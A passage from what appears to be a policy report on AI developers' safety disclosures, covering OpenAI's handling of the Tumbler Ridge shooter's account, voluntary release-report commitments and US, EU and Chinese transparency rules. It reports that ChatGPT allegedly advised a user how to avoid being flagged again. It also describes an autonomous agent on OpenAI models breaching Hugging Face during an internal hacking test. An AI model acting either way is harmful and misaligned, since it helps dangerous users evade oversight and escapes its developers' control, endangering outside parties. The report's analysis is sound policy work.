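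The Act also requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. OpenAI applied its own threshold in June 2025 when it considered whether to tell the Canadian police about one of its users.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before taking her own life, the German broadcaster DW reported.

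OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. Its vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), explained its decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but did not refer her, because they had not found "credible and imminent planning". She had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted investigators after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

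What the reviewers saw is less certain. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by a law firm critical of the company, relays press reports that about a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to call the police. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones reported that on the banned account the shooter had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall. It also reported that on the second account ChatGPT had described the effects of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her how to avoid being flagged again. The magazine did not describe its sources, as Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* points out.

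If that account is accurate, the reviewers knew of a specific target but perhaps not of a date. Their decision could then have been consistent with OpenAI's threshold, and the problem would be the threshold. O'Leary came close to conceding this when she wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. She also wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

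OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. By September the company was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases, according to the AI minister's office (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). The office added that it was too early to call these measures sufficient, and that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing OpenAI's practices.

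The provincial government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. The province wants damages, including the cost of replacing the school, and changes to how OpenAI handles conversations that may signal violence. After another Mother Jones report in November, the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming government to continue the case (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026).

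### Privacy and calls to the police

*ChatGPT ar trebui să citească și să analizeze conversațiile referitoare la violență*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, interprets the province's lawsuit as implying that an AI company should monitor all its users' conversations for danger. Companies already do this to a large extent with software. The harder questions are when a person should read a conversation and when that person should call the police.

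A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more attackers, but also many more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent conversations, and ten of them belong to people who will later attack somebody. If the company referred eight of those ten and 5 per cent of everyone else, the police would receive about 508 names, or more than 60 for every attacker referred. Many people would accept 60 careful inquiries to prevent one school shooting. But OpenAI has argued that police arriving unannounced could distress a young person, and someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might stop telling anyone about them.

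People outside the companies need numbers to weigh these harms. A developer could publish how many accounts its staff reviewed for possible violence, how many it referred to the police, and how many of those the police considered credible. These figures would not identify users if the company combined those for small countries. Publishing the conversations, however, could expose users. In June 2025 the Tumbler Ridge account belonged to a teenager who had not yet attacked anyone, and a threat report about her could have exposed her without protecting the people she later killed. A regulator could examine such cases in confidence and check whether the company had followed its own criteria.

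The general criteria for a referral to law enforcement can be public. Publishing them might teach a few people what not to type, but ChatGPT was already giving that advice, if Mother Jones is right. In her letter, O'Leary listed "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" among OpenAI's plans but didn't say what the company would publish or when.

Companies should also announce when they change the criteria and whether they have applied the new ones to old cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which may well have been before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned and might have reported this one to the police in time.

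## The record of voluntary disclosure

Developers' promises about release reports have had gaps similar to those in OpenAI's plan to be open about its calls to the police. The leading companies made three sets of joint promises between 2023 and 2026. When some of these companies released models without reports, people disagreed about whether this broke the promises.

### What the companies promised

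On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Companies could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

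Eight more companies joined that September, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Elon Musk's xAI was in neither group. The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that California's transparency law has already ended them, but OpenAI still cited them in the June 2026 policy paper *A blueprint for a federal framework*.

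The next promise came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 16 original signatories, including all seven companies from July 2023, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

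The Seoul commitments are stricter than the American ones about releasing dangerous models but looser about reporting on each model. The companies promised "public transparency" about how they assessed and managed risks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations appears only in a list of best practices that the companies affirmed.

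The most recent promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no clause about publication. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint a committee of independent board members to receive all the resulting reports and see that problems are fixed. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

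Commentators disagree about how firm the accord's commitments are. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, whose author used to negotiate binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, objects that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the controls. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the companies' responsibilities explicit and clear. Each has a point. The list of controls depends on "should", but the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

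On either reading, the accord does not promise the public a report, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology, but people outside the companies may never see what the auditors found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

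### Which models, and by when

The 2023 commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". "Current" could mean the frontier in July 2023, in which case every later model more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries needs a report. It could also mean the frontier when a model is released, in which case only a model more powerful than everything already released needs one. Suppose five companies release models in the same year, all far more capable than GPT-4. All five owe reports under the first reading, but under the second, a company whose model is less powerful than one already released owes none, even if its model would be almost as useful to someone making a weapon.

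The text names GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models that a new model must surpass to be covered, which suggests, but does not establish, that the frontier is fixed. The Seoul definition is broader in one respect, since it covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

The commitments also do not define "significant," so a cheaper version of an existing model might not count. A company might argue that a preview is not yet a public release. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a report.

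However, the commitments say that companies should publish so that users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use. A report that appears months after people start using a model does little to help them. The introduction also treats publishing test results as part of making sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public". The better reading is that a report is due by launch, but a company that wanted to publish later could point out that the commitment sets no date.

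### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. It published no safety report at the time, and Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at the Seoul summit. *Google breaks its promises*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, noted that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety".

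Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* quoted a spokesperson who called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", and an AI governance expert who found the card's safety information "meager".

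Google's policy was to write technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). This is partly reasonable, because a preview can change before the final version, and a report on it may soon be out of date. But outsiders were already using the model, and calling it a preview did not make it less dangerous. Google could have published a short report in March and updated it later. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* accepts that Google may not technically have broken its promise, but objects that for weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done any safety testing.

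Google published the longer report in June 2025, when it made the model generally available. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians used an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, to accuse the company of violating its safety commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

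The parliamentarians were right that Google had kept the public waiting, but the Seoul text gave them little to hold Google to. It requires transparency but sets no deadline, and it treats reports on individual models as only a best practice. Google has since disclosed more than it did in the six-page card. In November 2025, for example, it published a separate report on the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 3 Pro.

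### GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card, and never wrote a system card for it. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that there would not be one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

If "frontier" means the most capable models available at the time, this is a good defence, because OpenAI was already selling models that reasoned better. If it means anything more capable than the best models of July 2023, OpenAI owed a report, since GPT-4.1 was clearly an improvement on GPT-4. The defence is sensible in that a model weaker than one the company has already tested is unlikely to introduce a new danger, but readers needed evidence that GPT-4.1 was weaker in the areas that matter. A page comparing its scores in biology and cybersecurity with those of a model that already had a system card would have been enough.

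OpenAI now documents lesser releases too, with addenda for updates and even a card for its image classifier.

Grok 4, unlike GPT-4.1, was its developer's flagship model. xAI released it on 9 July 2025 without a report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said publicly that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI later published a model card, dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, with results from tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

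xAI could not say that its best model fell short of the frontier, and it did not call Grok 4 a preview. But it had signed only the Seoul commitments, so it had never made the more specific American promise to report on each significant release. Its later practice was better. When it released Grok 4.1 that November, it published a card the same month. The 2026 accord was the first of the White House promises that xAI signed, and that one does not require reports.

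### What the transparency index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a broader view than three famous releases, which may not be typical. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and its use after release. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition submitted reports on their own practices, and the index team gathered the information for the other six.

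Wan and colleagues found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Part of this fall comes from the choice of companies. Those assessed for the first time included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and the paper's figures imply that the average without these three would be about 46. They therefore account for about five of the 17 points.

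The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but Wan and colleagues substantially revised them for 2025 and added new ones on how companies acquire data and how people use their models. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing anything it had published.

The 2024 average was also a flattering starting point. That year the index's researchers first asked companies to write reports for it, and each company made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise in the average score therefore came from companies answering the researchers' questions. Some companies did not submit a report the next year. The table lists the six companies for which Wan and colleagues report a fall in score.

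| Company | Fall in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who supplied the 2025 information |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2 | The company |
| Anthropic | 5 | The index team |
| Google | 6 | The company |
| OpenAI | 14 | The company |
| Meta | 29 | The company |
| Mistral | 37 | The index team |

Mistral might have lost fewer points if it had submitted a report, but Meta did submit one and still lost about half its score. Some of the decline is real. In 2024, for instance, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies probably became less open, but by less than 17 points on any consistent scale.

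The index is also a poor guide to how much companies publish about risk. Wan and colleagues found that developers are most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Companies tend to publish risk evaluations, but often with too little detail about the methods for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A company could therefore publish hundreds of pages about the risk of biological weapons and still get a mediocre score. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group that averages 36, while IBM scored 95.

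Five companies in that middle group belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but gain little from a high one.

### Releases by Chinese developers

The research firm SemiAnalysis asked more narrowly how many models came with published safety test results. According to the Indian Express, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It counted specific results for a named model, on matters such as harmful answers, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model for safety.

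Thirty-one of the 857 models, or 3.6 per cent, met this standard. Nine of those, or 1.1 per cent of the total, had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The companies may have tested some of these in private.

The percentages probably make the companies' record on their most important models look worse than it is. Nine companies released an average of 95 models each, which suggests that many were minor variants, and each variant counts as much as a flagship. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figures for American companies. An American count would include omissions like GPT-4.1, and probably some small models without their own test results.

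This objection applies less to a second finding. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cybersecurity, biology and loss of control. Leading American companies have published such tests for some of their main models, though sometimes late.

Of the nine companies, only Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was an original signatory of the Seoul commitments, so most of the missing disclosures broke no promise made there. The missing information still matters, particularly for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which let people download the weights of their flagship models. Outsiders can test those models themselves, but only after release, when it is too late to withdraw them.

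### How much the promises mattered

As the companies' joint promises to publish became weaker, their longest reports became much longer. In 2023 the companies promised to publish a report on each significant release, but in 2026 they promised reports to their own boards. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 was six pages long, while Anthropic's card for Fable 5 in June 2026 was 319.

A model card's length is only a rough guide to what a reader learns from it. The long card for Fable 5.1 has one sentence on its usage policy, while the card for GPT-6 Astra has nearly thirty pages on monitorability. Because each company chooses what to cover and in how much depth, even two thorough reports can be hard to compare.

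The companies' voluntary commitments to the White House seem to explain little of the difference between them. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, four months before it made any such commitment. Two years later, with the commitment in place, it published no card for GPT-4.1. Google and Anthropic had signed the same commitments but behaved quite differently in spring 2025.

Public criticism may have had more effect. Google published its card a week after Fortune reported that it was missing, and xAI published one after weeks of complaints. Both companies may have planned to publish anyway, and Google had said that more reports were coming. Criticism also requires somebody to notice that a card is missing, which is much more likely for a famous model than for one of the hundreds of Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted.

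The best evidence about voluntary disclosure comes from the two years after July 2023, when companies were mostly free to decide what to publish. Some published detailed reports at launch, while Google and xAI each let the public use a flagship model for weeks before publishing any safety results. Reports from 2026 are weaker evidence because the law now requires some of what they contain.

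## What the law requires at release

Developers of the most powerful models are now legally required to publish some information about risk. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though the most demanding parts of Illinois's don't apply until 2028. The European Union regulates the same models under its AI Act. Congress is considering a federal bill that could override the state laws.

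### California

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning is covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

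A developer must put the report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying means making the model available to someone outside the company, for example to use or modify. Giving it to an outside tester does not count, but selling it to a small group of vetted customers apparently does.

These definitions settle much of what the White House commitments of 2023 left open. The frontier is now defined by a fixed threshold, so a company cannot avoid the duty by arguing that a rival's model is better. The law makes no exception for previews, so if Google launched one above the threshold today, it could not wait three weeks to publish, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers still have some discretion over which modifications count as "substantial", but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they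 decide.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, which is a drawback of using a fixed number. A company that trained an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations would not have to produce a report. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

Every frontier developer's report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. They can put all of it in a system card.

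The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company that can pay for 10^26 operations has substantial resources even if its revenue is small. For example, a start-up with $300 million in sales and billions of dollars from investors could release a model as capable as any on the market, and its report would not have to mention biological weapons.

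The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the range of dangers in most system cards. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A bank hack in which a person closely directs the model probably meets none of these conditions, regardless of how much is stolen. Influence campaigns probably don't meet them either, so the law probably didn't require Anthropic to publish its inconclusive result on harmful manipulation.

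It is unclear how much a "summary" must contain. The developer whose model scored 55 per cent, give or take seven points, against a threshold of 60 might try to report only that the model was below the threshold. The best argument against this is that another part of SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. That ban also covers statements outside release reports, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

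The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a filter worked, but never asked to see the test results, might meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness one. The developer with the score of 55 would reply that its threshold was a single number and the score was below it. A court could accept that, or decide that a reasonable company would have mentioned a margin of error that reached the threshold.

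Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under this part of it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

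Large developers can also face the penalty if they don't follow their own frameworks. This makes policies that companies once adopted voluntarily legally enforceable, which gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model the next day, and explain the change a few weeks later.

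### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantially amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act uses the same computing threshold as California's law and requires all frontier developers that make their models available in New York to publish a report by the time of deployment. Companies that only build products on other developers' models are exempt. The penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

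New York's main addition is a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which will implement the Act and can make rules to do so (described in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). California gave no agency a similar power over release reports. The New York office might use it to specify what a summary of a risk assessment must contain, such as the number of attempts and the margin of error. Developers could object that such a rule goes beyond implementing the Act, so a court may have to decide how far the power extends.

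Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires an independent third party to audit developers' compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires an audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The Illinois requirement applies every year to developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold.

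A compliance audit mainly checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do. If the company's framework calls for testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can ask for the test records. But if the framework sets a careless threshold, a company that follows it should still pass. According to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315*, the Act also sets publication requirements for audit results. People outside the company should therefore learn something about what the auditor found. The White House accord of September 2026 contains no such promise.

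Illinois's requirements for release reports and audits start on 1 January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Registration and incident reporting begin a year earlier. The later start for reports and audits should make little difference to what the public can read in 2027, because nearly every developer it affects will also have users in California and New York. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

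Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* observes that the three laws, as written, apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. Read literally, that includes Chinese companies whose models cross the computing threshold, though an American state might struggle to collect a penalty from a company that does no business there beyond offering its model for download.

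### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act applies more broadly. It places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whatever the developer's revenue. It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

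The Code of Practice details how companies that sign it can meet the Act's duties. Signatories give the AI Office the full Model Report. Developers that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that they comply.

Developers' obligations to the public are much less certain. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

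The measure seems to call for a public summary in most cases, because outside scientists often notice what officials miss, so publication usually helps to assess the risk. A measure on public transparency would have little purpose if a report to the regulator always made publication unnecessary. A company could still argue that a summary is rarely necessary, since the AI Office already has the full report and can act on it. The company makes the first judgement, and a reader who finds no summary cannot tell whether the company considered publishing one. For the model that scored 55, the AI Office would receive the score and the reasoning, but the public might not receive either.

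The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, so Europeans have a clearer right to know what kind of data went into a model than whether it could help someone make a virus.

The EU has much stronger powers than the American states to act on what it receives. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, working through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

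China relies on reporting to the state. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the general public. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The authorities publish lists of registered services, but developers do not have to publish their test results. Some of the 813 Chinese models for which SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure may therefore have gone through an official assessment. Such an assessment would be weak evidence about a model's biological weapons risk, since the rules largely concern political and other unlawful content.

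### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It uses California's computing threshold but measures a developer's size differently. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A start-up with $300 million in sales and billions from investors would qualify. A third tier, for "very large" developers, begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

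The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every frontier developer, whatever its size, to publish a report by the time it deploys a model, with information on each catastrophic risk assessment it carried out under its safety framework and the results. Only large developers need to have a framework, so a smaller company without one might have nothing to report, even though the requirement looks stricter than California's law.

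The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons, which California's omits, so it might cover a thief who directs a model's attack on a bank if the losses were large enough. The bill would also let developers postpone publication when they release a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, if they sent the report to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. A developer that redacts a published report would have to give this official the full version, whereas California only requires the developer to keep it.

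The rule on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only the release report, and it applies only if the developer "knowingly" made an inaccurate statement or conveyed a false impression. An attorney general would have to prove what people at the company knew, which is usually harder than proving that a statement was misleading.

The federal penalties are much heavier than California's because each day counts as a separate violation. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model. If a similar delay broke both laws, California could seek up to $1 million, assuming the missing report was a single violation. The federal limit for 42 days would be $42 million. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive reports.

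Large developers would need an annual audit and would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The very large ones would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own policy. The assessments would go to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

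In exchange, the bill would override most of the state rules. Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. An earlier draft from June would have overridden state laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, but section 9 has no expiry date.

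The timing could also leave a gap, because developers would have a year after enactment to publish the federal framework, but section 9 has no delayed start date. During that year, a large developer could argue that the state duties had already ended. It would still owe a federal release report, but with no federal framework in force, it might dispute how much the report had to contain about risk.

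On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would change section 9 of the bill to "floor preemption", meaning state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the plan ten days later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Under the new version, Illinois could probably keep any audit requirement stricter than the federal one.

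Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. If the bill has not passed by the time the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democratic majorities in both houses, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, the Associated Press (2026) expects an uphill battle, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

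The table compares the state laws and the EU's rules with the federal bill as its sponsors introduced it.

| Regime | Computing line | Who must report on catastrophic or systemic risk | What the public receives at release | Annual outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Summaries of risk assessments and results | No | $1 million per violation |
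| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | No | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (reports from 2028) | 10^26 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25, as a presumption | All developers above the line | A summary, if "necessary" | No, but signatories must justify using no outside evaluator | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
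| FRONTIER Act (not in force) | 10^26 | All developers above the line, for assessments under a framework | Information on risk assessments and results | Yes, for large developers | $1 million per violation per day |

### Models used inside the company

A duty that begins at release does not cover the period when only the developer is using the model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began during an internal test of the models' hacking ability and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hugging Face was therefore exposed to that model's risks before anyone was required to publish a report on it.

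California's law also covers large developers' internal use of their own models. Each developer's published framework must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can read the framework but not the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosing such material could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident.

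Three months is a long time at the current pace of AI development. A company that began using a new model the day after filing a summary could rely on it for nearly three months before the state learned of it, and might have replaced the model by then.

Whether developers must report an event like the Hugging Face breach also depends on how the law defines an incident. California requires them to report loss of control over a model or theft of its weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident without any injury, but not if it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Unless the damage reached the catastrophic level, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report this breach as a critical safety incident. The federal bill does not require injury for loss of control or stolen weights,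 so it might cover a similar case, but the developer would report it to the Under Secretary in confidence.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of dangerous systems. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach. In response to the same incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, which he co-sponsors (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

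Secrecy is easier to justify before a release than after it. Rivals could learn about a product months in advance, and a description of an unreleased model's hacking ability might encourage someone to steal the model. But these reasons do not justify keeping everything confidential. A developer could announce that it was using a model above one of its published thresholds, and that its safeguards for that level were in place, without naming the model or describing the tests until later.

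Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act may close part of the gap. Lau and colleagues write that it would also require disclosures and audits about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop new models mostly without people. That work happens largely inside companies. The text of the revised bill would determine whether the public sees any of the disclosures.

### Usage policies

The release reports contain little about how developers enforce their usage policies. SB 53 requires a developer to state "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model, and the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. The single sentence and link in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 would probably meet this requirement. Neither text requires a developer to disclose in the release report how it detects violations, how many accounts it bans, how often it bans the wrong people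 or when it calls the police.

The rules on catastrophic risk could require companies to disclose some of this. If a company's framework relies on account monitoring to catch people who want to build weapons, the monitoring is a mitigation, and the company must describe its approach in the framework. The company would not have to give figures, and it could leave out monitoring for fraud, harassment or threats against a school.

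The Tumbler Ridge shootings fall well outside these laws. California's definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Eight people died in the shootings, and the model neither helped to make any of the listed kinds of weapon nor acted on its own. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the case as a critical safety incident or to tell the public that it had changed its criteria for contacting the police. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring regular figures on enforcement, but its reporting schedule is not tied to model releases.

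## Who checks the reports, and what follows when they fall short

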